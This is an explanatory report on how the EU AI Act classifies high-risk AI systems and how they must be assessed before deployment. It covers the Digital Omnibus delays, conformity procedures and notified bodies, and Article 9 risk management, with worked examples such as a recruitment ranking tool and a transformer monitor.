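# How high-risk AI systems must be assessed for safety and reliability before deployment under the EU AI Act

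## What the two laws are and when they apply

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act regulates AI according to the harm each use could do. It prohibits some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and requires chatbot makers to let people know that they are dealing with a machine. Its most detailed requirements concern high-risk AI systems. Most AI falls outside these rules. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, prepared the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

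The company behind a high-risk system must assess its risks, test it and document that it meets the law before anyone buys or uses it. Article 6 of the Act determines which systems are high-risk. Some have uses listed in Annex III, in areas such as biometrics, employment, education and law enforcement. Others are part of products, such as medical devices and lifts, that are already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I.

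These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), commonly called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which people sometimes compare with the EU AI Act, coordinates federal AI research and provides for a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Unlike the EU AI Act, it has no high-risk category and does not require companies to assess a system before deploying it. Almost all the obligations described in the rest of this report are therefore European.

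### A law built like product safety law

The AI Act follows a method that the EU adopted in 1985 and has since applied to many products, including toys, lifts and medical devices. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, write general requirements into the law, and technical standards provide the details. The manufacturer shows that its product meets the requirements, keeps a file of the evidence and puts the CE marking on the product, which may then be sold in every member state. Usually no public official approves a product before it goes on sale, and this is also true of AI systems. Authorities mostly check products that are already on the market.

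The law sets general requirements, and standards supply the technical detail. For lifts, the law requires that the car must not fall freely, and a standard gives the engineer the safety factors and test loads. Article 15 of the AI Act likewise requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. A standard can specify how to choose that level and measure it. Without a standard, the company has to decide this itself and be ready to defend its choice.

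This method suits AI less well than it suits lifts, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and there is no agreed test for discrimination equivalent to a lift's test load. The Act's requirements target risks particular to AI, such as bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness and vulnerability to attack. The law on each product covers its other dangers. For example, a medical scanner that contains AI must still meet the medical device rules on electric shock, which the AI Act does not repeat.

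The requirements for the system itself stand in Articles 8 to 15, which make up Section 2 of the Act's Chapter III.

| Article | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 8 | Meet all the requirements in the section, in light of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art |
| 9 | Run a risk management system throughout the system's life |
| 10 | Use training, validation and testing data of suitable quality |
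| 11 | Draw up technical documentation before marketing and keep it up to date |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging of events |
| 13 | Give users clear instructions and the information they need to interpret the output |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it and step in |
| 15 | Achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |

### Who has to show what

Most of the legal terms come from the Act's list of definitions, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* gives the amended text. For example, a software firm that develops a program to rank job applicants and sells it under its own name is the program's *provider*. The definition also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name or trademark, so a recruitment agency that commissions the program from a contractor and brands it becomes the provider instead of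 the contractor. The definition applies whether or not customers pay for the system.

A supermarket chain that buys the program to shortlist cashiers is a *deployer* because it uses the system under its own authority. Someone who uses AI outside any professional activity is not a deployer. If the chain builds the program for its own hiring, it is both the provider and the deployer, because under the Act, first use in-house counts as putting the system into service.

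The *intended purpose* is the use the provider specifies for the system in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation, including the context and conditions of use. If the firm's brochure offers the program for ranking applicants to shop-floor jobs, the firm must assess it for that use. Providers therefore set much of the scope of their own assessment, and a careless claim in an advertisement can widen it. They must also consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, such as a customer using the rankings to decide which existing staff to dismiss, so they can't define the scope too narrowly.

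*Conformity assessment* is the process of demonstrating whether the system fulfils Articles 8 to 15. Under *internal control*, the procedure in Annex VI, the provider does this itself. The applicant-ranking firm checks its own program against the requirements without an outsider. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, an annotated copy of the rules on assessment, internal control is the procedure for every area in Annex III except biometrics.

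A *notified body* is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess conformity and has reported to the Commission. A firm whose cameras identify people by their faces at a stadium gate would need one if it had no harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications to follow. The notified body would examine the technical documentation and the firm's quality management system, meaning its internal procedures for designing and checking its products.

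A *harmonised standard* is a technical standard that a European standards organisation (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request to support a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI standards come from JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021 with experts from industry, academia and society. Following the standards is voluntary, but the *presumption of conformity* gives providers a strong reason to do so. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, authorities must start from the assumption that a system following it meets the requirements the standard covers.

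Suppose the Journal cites a standard on event logging and the applicant-ranking firm follows it. An inspector who doubts the logs then has to show what is wrong with them. Without the standard, the firm would have to argue its case from the general words of Article 12. Article 40, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, limits the presumption to the requirements that the cited standard covers, so the firm would still need its own evidence that the rankings are accurate.

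### The timetable and why it moved

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* both set out the dates as they stand after the Omnibus. The ones that matter most for high-risk systems are these:

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's definitions and most of its prohibitions |
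| 2 August 2025 | The rules on notified bodies and national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules for Annex III uses (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | The high-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

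EU lawmakers explained the delay in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Omnibus. The standards, the national authorities and the member states' arrangements for conformity assessment were all late. The lawmakers concluded that starting on the original date under those conditions would have raised compliance costs by more than keeping the date was worth.

Without cited standards, no provider can use the presumption of conformity, and a provider of biometric systems also cannot use internal control. If the member states have not yet designated enough notified bodies, that provider may find nobody to carry out the assessment it needs.

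The Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law. According to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the EU split off the AI part and hurried it through so that the new dates would take effect before the old ones. The amendment entered into force six days before the rules for Annex III would have started to apply.

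The Commission proposed that the rules apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available for Annex III uses, and twelve months after for regulated products. Parliament and the Council rejected this mechanism in favour of fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), an account of the negotiations by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas.

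The difference is smaller than it sounds because the European Commission's plan also had an end date. The rules would have started no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses (16 months after the original date) and 2 August 2028 for regulated products (12 months after), whether or not the standards were ready. Lawmakers in effect made these latest possible dates the only ones. Providers can now plan around a fixed date, and the rules can no longer start earlier. Neither version protects a provider if the standards are late again. Under the recitals, the Commission should have standards and guidance in place in good time, but recitals only guide interpretation, and the Omnibus sets no consequence if it fails to do so. Some guidance will come late even if it is on schedule. Providers must include a plan for monitoring their systems after sale in their technical documentation, but the Commission's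 guidance on that monitoring is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the Omnibus largely cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time. White & Case likewise told clients that the extension does little to reduce the work. The Omnibus does change little in Articles 8 to 15. It adjusts the wording on data in Article 10, lets somewhat larger companies use the simplified documentation that Article 11 already allowed for small and medium-sized ones, and leaves the text of the other six articles unchanged.

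It goes further for some regulated products. The Act's requirements no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into machinery law that apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission must also specify, by 2 August 2027, where other product laws already protect people equally well, so that the matching duties under the AI Act can be reduced. How much work that saves will depend on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

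### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. *Article 111* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives both the old and new wording. For the applicant-ranking program, the date is 2 December 2027, so a provider that launches it earlier may avoid the high-risk rules until it makes such a change.

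The Omnibus's recitals clarify that the exemption applies to a system's "type and model", not to each copy. A provider that lawfully places one unit on the market before the deadline may keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification, as long as the design stays the same. The firm could sell its first licence in November 2027 and keep selling the same version for years without assessing its conformity with Articles 8 to 15. This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and then put off improvements, because a significant design change would make the system subject to all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment.

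Much depends on what counts as a significant change. A recital of the original Act, reproduced by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee in its initial conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. An exempt system never had an initial conformity assessment, so the definition is hard to apply to it. The recital also counts changes of intended purpose, whereas Article 111(2) mentions only design. If the program's provider began to offer it unchanged for selecting university students, the provider could cite the article to argue that the exemption still applied, while an authority could dispute this by citing the recital.

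A provider that retrains its model every few months will probably find it hard to claim for long that the design is unchanged, while a device with fixed software could stay exempt for many years of production. It is unclear from the article and the recitals whether moving the same software to a different chip changes the design.

The exemption does not cover the Act's prohibitions, which apply to old and new systems alike. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the systems' design has not changed. AI components of the EU's own large databases, such as those for border control, must comply by 31 December 2030 if they went into service before 2 August 2027.

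## Deciding whether a system is high-risk and who must assess it

Before it starts work on the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, a provider must decide whether Article 6 makes its system high-risk and, if so, which assessment procedure Article 43 prescribes. The provider makes both decisions itself, but market surveillance authorities, the national offices that check products on sale, can overrule it afterwards.

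The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the most detailed help available. They came out on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the deadline in the Act, and the Commission took comments until 23 July. In September, the Commission's help page for businesses, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still had only the draft. According to Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

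The European Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that they are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Authorities will probably still use them as a starting point. The guidelines predate the Omnibus and quote the previous definition of a safety component, so providers have to check them against the amended text.

### AI in regulated products

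Article 6(1) concerns products that already have an EU safety law of their own. An AI system in this group is high-risk if it meets both of these conditions:

- It is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in Annex I, or it is such a product itself.
- That law calls for a third party to assess the product's conformity.

Section A of Annex I lists the laws on toys, recreational craft, lifts, equipment for explosive atmospheres, radio equipment, pressure equipment, cableways, protective equipment, gas appliances, medical devices and in vitro diagnostics. Section B lists those on vehicles, aircraft, marine equipment, railways and, since July 2026, machinery. Articles 8 to 15 apply directly only to products covered by Section A. An AI system delivered through a software update or as a remote service can also meet the conditions.

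Most disputes will probably be about what counts as a *safety component*. A component qualifies if it has a safety function, meaning that the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, as with a system that monitors gas concentrations and shuts down a plant. It also qualifies if a malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the provider meant it for. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, added the explanation of a safety function. According to its recitals, the old definition was unclear and risked making too many systems high-risk.

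The Omnibus also added three paragraphs to Article 6. Their wording appears in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. Under paragraph 1a, a system is not a safety component if it is used only for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control. Under paragraph 1b, a system whose failure would endanger health and safety is a safety component even if paragraph 1a would exclude it. Providers therefore can't rely on paragraph 1a until they have established that a failure would not endanger health and safety.

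The European Commission gives the example of AI that tunes the combustion in a gas appliance to save energy. Saving energy is not a safety function, so paragraph 1a would exclude the system if only its purpose mattered. But the system is a safety component if the appliance's design means that a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that learns a family's routine and adjusts the heating schedule is not a safety component, because the worst result is a cold house or a higher bill.

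The same reasoning applies to AI that times the closing of lift doors, even if the provider sells it as a way to move people faster, but not to AI that recommends music in a toy.

The provider has much more control over the result of the function test than over that of the failure test, because it decides what its product is for, while the danger of a malfunction depends on how the product is built. To show that a malfunction would be harmless, the provider must analyse how the system can fail and what each failure would cause. A company that wants to treat its combustion optimiser as harmless therefore has to do part of a risk assessment first.

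In the Commission's draft, failure includes wrong outputs, loss of availability, gradual drift and answers that come too late. The danger must be more than a theoretical possibility, and purely financial loss or inconvenience does not count. The cause of the failure can be inside the product, such as a programming error, or outside it, such as input in an unexpected format. The Commission does not mention defective chips, but a chip that corrupts a calculation is also a fault inside the product.

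The new paragraphs are less clear about property. The definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but paragraph 1b mentions only health and safety. If an optimiser's failure could wreck a boiler without hurting anyone, its provider could argue that paragraph 1a excludes the optimiser and that paragraph 1b does not bring it back in. An authority could answer that a function that can destroy the boiler is not a "non-safety" one.

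### When a product law calls for a third party

Even a dangerous component is not high-risk under Article 6(1) unless the product law also requires a third-party assessment. EU product laws take their assessment procedures from a common set of modules, lettered A to H. Under module A, which the law reserves for simple products that pose little risk to the public, the manufacturer carries out the whole assessment itself. Most of the other modules require a notified body to examine the design, the production or both.

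Some laws require third-party assessment only in certain cases. The EU's new toy law, for example, lets manufacturers of certain toys use module A only if they apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements. The Commission counts such products as meeting the third-party condition, even when the manufacturer applies the standards and no notified body assesses the toy. A recital in the toy law supports this reading. Under a narrower reading, two identical toys could fall into different risk classes because their manufacturers chose different assessment procedures.

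Paragraph 1c, the last addition, covers products that need third-party assessment for reasons unrelated to health and safety. The main example is radio equipment, which a notified body may have to check for interference with other users of the radio spectrum. That check no longer counts towards classifying the AI in the device as high-risk.

### The uses in Annex III

Article 6(2) classifies systems as high-risk based on their intended use, whether or not they are part of a regulated product. Annex III groups these uses into eight areas.

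| Point | Area | An example of a listed use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure | Safety components in the electricity supply |
| 3 | Education | Deciding who gets a university place |
| 4 | Employment | Selecting job applicants |
| 5 | Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness |
| 6 | Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence |
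| 7 | Migration and borders | Helping to examine asylum applications |
| 8 | Justice and democracy | Assisting judges |

Only the uses listed in the annex are high-risk, so a system can work in one of these areas without being high-risk. According to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, the biometrics point covers software that sorts people by ethnic origin but not software that estimates age or gender for advertising. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove uses.

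Classification depends on the intended purpose, and a general assistant can have a high-risk purpose even if its provider did not plan one. If the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out the uses in Annex III, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. Excluding them in one line of the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests them. A customer can also give a system a high-risk purpose. For example, an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants takes on the provider's duties.

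A system covered by Annex III remains covered even if a person makes the final decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement matters only as evidence of how limited the system's own task is. A provider also cannot avoid Annex III by splitting its product into modules that each look harmless. If the modules' joint output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission assesses them as one system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

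### Exemptions under Article 6(3)

A provider can exempt an Annex III system from high-risk classification if the system plays only a minor role in a decision and meets at least one of four conditions. This exemption does not apply to systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1).

The first condition is that the system performs a narrow procedural task. Software that sorts school applications by the year group applied for would qualify, but software that marks some documents as "less useful" would not, because that is already a judgement on the case.

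A system can also qualify by improving the result of work a person has finished. For instance, it may flag contradictions in a completed report, as long as it doesn't reach a materially different conclusion.

The exemption for detecting decision patterns allows a little more. A school could use software to find inconsistencies in a teacher's past marks and could then change a mark, provided that someone properly reviews the case first.

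The last category is preparatory tasks, such as finding the legal provisions an official needs for a benefits decision. A system that recommends whether to grant the benefit goes beyond preparation.

The Commission reads all four conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. But it does not require a separate finding that a system is harmless, so a system that meets one of the conditions is exempt even if some risk remains.

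A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their work performance, health or reliability. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring pattern. Such a tool would normally fall under the third exemption, but this one remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. Customs software that rates the risk of a shipment from its route and contents does not profile anyone.

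A provider that relies on an exemption must write down its assessment before it markets the system, show it to an authority on request and register the system in a public EU database. The Omnibus kept these duties but shortened the registration form. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that two entries were removed: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of member states where the system is on sale. The public can still see which condition the provider relies on, but not the reasoning behind it.

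### Which procedure applies

Article 43 assigns a procedure to each kind of high-risk system.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or common specifications applied in full | The provider chooses internal control or an outside assessment | Optional |
| Biometrics, in all other cases | Outside assessment under Annex VII | Required |
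| Annex III, points 2 to 8 | Internal control under Annex VI | None |
| Products under Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, with Articles 8 to 15 added | Depends on the product law |
| Products under Annex I, Section B | The product law's own procedure | Depends on the product law |

*Common specifications* are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. If a system falls under both Section A and Annex III, the provider follows the product law's procedure.

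The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The AI Office is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI. The Omnibus also made it responsible for any outside assessment required for AI in very large online platforms and for systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The Office assigns the work to a notified body, and the provider pays.

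In seven of the eight areas in Annex III, no notified body takes part in assessing high-risk systems. It is a common mistake to think that every high-risk system needs a third party. Even the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur makes it, writing on its website that notified bodies must be involved if a system counts as high-risk.

For products, Article 43(3), as amended by the Omnibus, leaves manufacturers whatever choice of assessment procedure the product law gives them. A toymaker that can assess its toys itself by following harmonised standards keeps this option when it adds a high-risk AI component. Article 6(1) seems to imply that every such product must have a third-party assessment, because it makes a system high-risk only if the product law calls for one.

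However, the toymaker can use this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications covering all of Articles 8 to 15. If these are missing for even one article, it must go to a notified body. The same paragraph of the Act also says that manufacturers need not choose a third party only because their product contains high-risk AI, which is hard to reconcile with the condition when there are no AI standards to follow. The specific condition probably prevails over this general assurance, so the delay in standards is likely to raise costs for the manufacturers that the amendment was meant to help.

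### Machinery and overlapping rules

Machinery, for example, is in Section B. A camera system that stops a robot arm when someone steps into the robot's cell is still a high-risk safety component under Article 6(1) if machinery law requires a third-party assessment, but its manufacturer will take the AI requirements from machinery law instead of from Articles 8 to 15.

According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational safety body EUROGIP, the Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027, and the AI requirements will follow later. Those requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, as well as its rules on the system itself. Until AI standards exist under the machinery law, manufacturers can use the ones written for the AI Act and benefit from the same presumption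 of conformity.

The manufacturer should then need one assessment for the whole machine instead of two, though EUROGIP cautions that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The move covers only systems that are high-risk as part of the machine. If a warehouse robot's software also rated the performance of the people working beside it, that use would fall under the employment point of Annex III and the AI Act would apply to it directly.

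Manufacturers of Section A products got a smaller concession. Article 2(13) lets the Commission reduce duties under Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already imposes matching ones, provided the overall level of protection doesn't fall. The Commission must specify the systems, duties and conditions. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. A measure adopted on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, might therefore not take effect until November 2027 or even February 2028. It can take effect sooner if both tell the Commission that they won't object.

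### The notified bodies

A body that tests lifts or medical devices needs a designation under the AI Act to assess AI as well. The Omnibus makes this designation easier to obtain. Where the product law provides for it, a body can apply for designation under that law and the AI Act at the same time and go through a single assessment. A body that already works under several Section A laws applies only once.

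Under Article 43(3), a body notified under a Section A law may assess high-risk AI before receiving its designation under the AI Act, if the authorities have checked that it meets the Act's main conditions on independence and competence. It must apply for designation by 28 January 2028.

According to a recital, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it in January 2028. The rules for AI in regulated products start to apply in August 2028, so the power would expire six months before manufacturers need it. The article sets a deadline for the application but no end date for the power. On that reading, a body that applied in time could keep using the power while its application was pending. The article carries more legal weight than the recital, but a manufacturer planning an assessment for mid-2028 would do well to ask its notified body about the status of that body's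 application.

Each designation covers only certain kinds of AI, identified by codes in the new Annex XIV. The AIP codes stand for the product laws in Section A, from AIP 0102 for toys to AIP 0112 for in vitro diagnostics. There is no AIP 0101, which would have been the code for machinery. Three AIB codes cover biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. The AIH codes describe the technology, with separate codes for structured data, sound and other signals, text, images and video, generative AI, and emerging types such as agents. A body needs the right combination of codes for the system it assesses. For example, a body designated for toys and text could not assess a toy that recognises faces unless its designation also covered images.

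No official total of the notified bodies designated so far is readily available. The trade publication Medtech Insight reported early on that some member states were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies (*Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*). The Commission's public database of notified bodies, NANDO, shows whether a particular body has the designation and codes that a product needs.

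### A recruitment tool and a medical imaging device

The program from the previous section that ranks job applicants is high-risk. It is not part of a regulated product, so Article 6(1) does not apply, but the provider sells it for selecting applicants, a use covered by point 4 of Annex III. Ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling, which rules out every exemption, even if a recruiter always makes the decision. The provider carries out the assessment itself under internal control.

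A program that only converted CVs into a standard layout and removed duplicates could be exempt from high-risk classification, because it would perform a narrow procedural task. The provider could record the exemption and register the program. The program would lose the exemption if the provider sold it as the first stage of the ranking system, because the Commission would assess the two together.

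Software that marks suspected tumours on CT scans is a device in its own right under the medical device rules, so the provider does not have to ask whether it is a safety component. Paragraph 1a doesn't apply either, since it only limits what counts as a safety component. Software that informs a diagnosis generally belongs to a class of device that a notified body must assess, which makes it high-risk under Article 6(1).

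The manufacturer follows the procedure in the medical device rules, and its notified body examines compliance with Articles 8 to 15 in the same assessment. That body would need codes AIP 0111 for medical devices and AIH 0204 for images, or the interim power. The manufacturer cannot avoid the notified body by following standards, an option the Omnibus preserved for toymakers, because the medical device rules do not offer it for this class of device.

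### The transformer monitor

An invented device for the electricity grid illustrates a harder case. A high-voltage transformer in a substation converts electricity from the transmission lines to a lower voltage for the regional grid. It contains many tonnes of insulating oil. If the insulation inside it breaks down, an electric arc can vaporise some of the oil, burst the tank and start a fire.

Suppose a firm sells a monitor that reads the current, temperature and pressure sensors on a substation transformer many times a second. A neural network classifies the readings as normal operation, a harmless disturbance or a dangerous fault. If the network detects a dangerous fault, the monitor opens the circuit breakers and disconnects the transformer without waiting for a person. The network runs on a chip in the substation so that the monitor can act quickly and doesn't depend on a link to a data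 centre. The substation also has conventional protection relays, but they miss some of the faults the monitor is meant to detect.

The monitor can miss a real fault, in which case the transformer may burn. It can also mistakenly detect a fault and disconnect a healthy transformer, which may cut off electricity to a town.

Article 6(1) does not apply, because no law in Annex I covers the transformer. Machinery law expressly excludes high-voltage transformers. If the monitor sent its reports over a mobile network, radio equipment law would apply, and a notified body might have to check the monitor's use of the spectrum. Under paragraph 1c, that check would not count as the third-party assessment that Article 6(1) requires. For the safety of radio equipment, the manufacturer can use module A, which lets it assess the equipment itself.

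That leaves point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the Commission's test. The system must be a safety component, it must be used in running one of the listed services, such as the electricity supply, and the company using it must be a "critical entity". A critical entity is a company that a member state has identified under a separate EU directive as providing an essential service.

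The monitor is a safety component because its purpose is to protect the transformer and the people near it. The European Commission gives the contrasting example of a system that predicts outages and warns the grid control centre. That system is not high-risk, because it does not act by itself, it is only one precaution among several, and a false warning does not cause an outage. The monitor, however, acts on its own, is the only safeguard against some faults, and disconnects the transformer when it raises a false alarm. If independent relays caught all the same faults, the firm would have a better argument that the monitor is not high-risk, since the Commission takes such backups into account.

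Systems that only advise are harder to classify. The Commission lists as high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on matters such as shutdowns, but not one that detects them so that an operator can check them. It also lists a system that forecasts grid imbalances as not high-risk because the link to any harm is indirect, although it accepts that errors could affect the grid's stability. The test in paragraph 1b, which became law after the draft guidelines, is only whether a failure would endanger health and safety. It does not mention a direct link, so the Commission may have to change these classifications in the final guidelines.

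Under the condition about critical entities, the monitor would be high-risk if used by a national grid company that its government has identified as critical, but not if used by a factory with the same transformer and no such status. The firm may not know which customers have the status, because they don't have to disclose it. The Commission suggests that providers can build to the high-risk requirements anyway, and that critical entities can demand this in their purchasing terms without saying why. In practice, a firm that markets the monitor to grid companies has little choice but to meet those requirements. The monitor doesn't qualify for the exemptions in Article 6(3), because disconnecting a transformer is neither a procedural nor a preparatory task.

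The monitor is therefore high-risk, and the firm assesses it under internal control. No notified body reviews the evidence before the device is installed in a substation, even though a failure could start a fire or black out a town. The software that marks tumours gets an outside assessment because medical device law already required one. Annex I lists no equivalent law for electricity infrastructure, so the monitor gets an independent check before installation only if the grid company asks for one in its contract.

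## Assessing and reducing risk under Article 9

Article 9, which the Omnibus left unchanged, sets out how the provider of a high-risk system must work out what harm the system could do, reduce that harm and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

Paragraph 1, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to document and maintain a *risk management system*, meaning an organised procedure rather than software. Under paragraph 2, this procedure continues throughout the AI system's life, and the provider must regularly review it and add what it learns from monitoring after sale. If grid companies report in the third year that the transformer monitor trips during thunderstorms, the provider must reopen its assessment.

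### Identifying the risks

The provider starts by identifying the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when the system is used for its intended purpose. The Act does not define "reasonably foreseeable". Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, takes it to mean what a reasonable provider ought to predict, given current knowledge of how people behave and where they will use the system. He compares this to the test for negligence in the law on damages. On that reading, a provider can't excuse itself for missing a risk that its competitors routinely check for, but it doesn't have to anticipate failures that no sensible investigation would have found.

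Under paragraph 9, the provider must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or, as appropriate, other vulnerable groups. Some of the candidates that the applicant-ranking program sorts for supermarket jobs may be 16 or 17 and have no work history to score. The monitor may affect vulnerable people who live far from the substation. A false disconnection would inconvenience most of a town but could kill someone who uses a ventilator at home.

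Article 9 does not list the risks to look for. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) derived a list from the wording of the high-risk requirements. The team, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, used words such as "shall" and "must" to split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate obligations. They then removed permissions, introductory phrases, duties that fall on bodies such as the Commission, and everything from Article 8, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these into requirements about AI-specific risks, processes and documents, with each vote weighted by the rater's confidence.

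Only 27 of the 87 requirements concerned an AI-specific risk, while 40 concerned processes and 20 documents. All 18 from Article 9 concerned processes. Two researchers compiled a list of 40 risk sources from the raters' descriptions. Seventeen concern data, such as inaccurate labels, and thirteen concern how people and AI work together, such as *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The other ten are technical and include deliberate tampering with training data.

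The raters agreed least on which requirements concerned AI risks, and the whole list depends on that judgement. They also worked at the same institution, and a group that included lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently. The list predates the Omnibus, which changed some of the wording in Article 10. All but one of the list's entries on data come from that article.

Schnitzer and colleagues call their list a minimum, and the transformer monitor shows why. The firm would identify missed faults, false disconnections and operators relying too much on the monitor from the entries on insufficient accuracy and automation bias. But no entry covers incoming data that changes after training, as when a sensor drifts. Hardware appears only as "inappropriate hardware", which comes from the rule that the instructions must state what computing resources the system needs. That entry doesn't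 cover a suitable chip that develops a fault, and the closest one that might is the general entry on lack of robustness. A firm that used the list as a checklist could overlook both risks.

### Estimating them, including under misuse

The provider next estimates how likely and how severe each risk is, both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must also take measures against the risks of misuse, because paragraph 5 covers all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated under paragraph 2. Paragraph 2 alone leaves this unclear, since point (a) mentions only the intended purpose when it tells the provider to identify risks, and point (d) requires measures against the risks identified under (a).

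Misuse can be innocent. Teichmann gives the example of a busy doctor who relies too heavily on a diagnostic aid or uses it on patients it was not meant for. According to a recital he cites, the provider does not have to retrain its model for every such case. The provider may still need to build limits into the product, or at least include warnings.

The Act does not prescribe a method for scoring risks. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) describes the method that established industries use. The manufacturer defines levels of severity and likelihood, scores each hazard on both, and looks up the combination in a matrix that shows which risks it must reduce. In the paper's example, severity is negligible if the harm causes at most temporary discomfort, moderate if it causes a minor injury that needs treatment, and significant if it could cause death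 or serious or permanent injury. A harm is unlikely if it is rare, possible if it will probably occur a few times in the system's lifetime, and very likely if it happens frequently or always. Manufacturers may use numerical probabilities instead.

### Risks the provider can do something about

Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. The monitor's maker is not responsible for a grid company's decision to keep old transformers in service or cut its maintenance staff, but it can tell the company which relays and inspections the monitor depends on. Because a provider can warn about almost any risk it knows of, paragraph 3 probably excludes few risks.

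Read literally, Article 9(3) excludes any risk that neither design nor information could reduce, so the provider would never have to judge whether that risk was acceptable, even if it was the most serious one. This can hardly be the intention, since Article 9(5) requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable. A provider that finds such a risk would be unwise to leave it out of its records.

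### The order of measures

Paragraph 5 lists the measures in this order:

1. Eliminate or reduce the risk through design and development, as far as technically feasible.
2. Where appropriate, add controls for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.
3. Give deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, training.

*Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026), from the German electrotechnical association VDE, maintains that the ranking of measures comes from the technical standard, not from Article 9. But Article 9 itself seems to imply a ranking, because it reserves controls for risks "that cannot be eliminated", which means the provider must already have tried to eliminate them. Either way, a provider that prints a warning where it could have changed the design will find that choice hard to defend.

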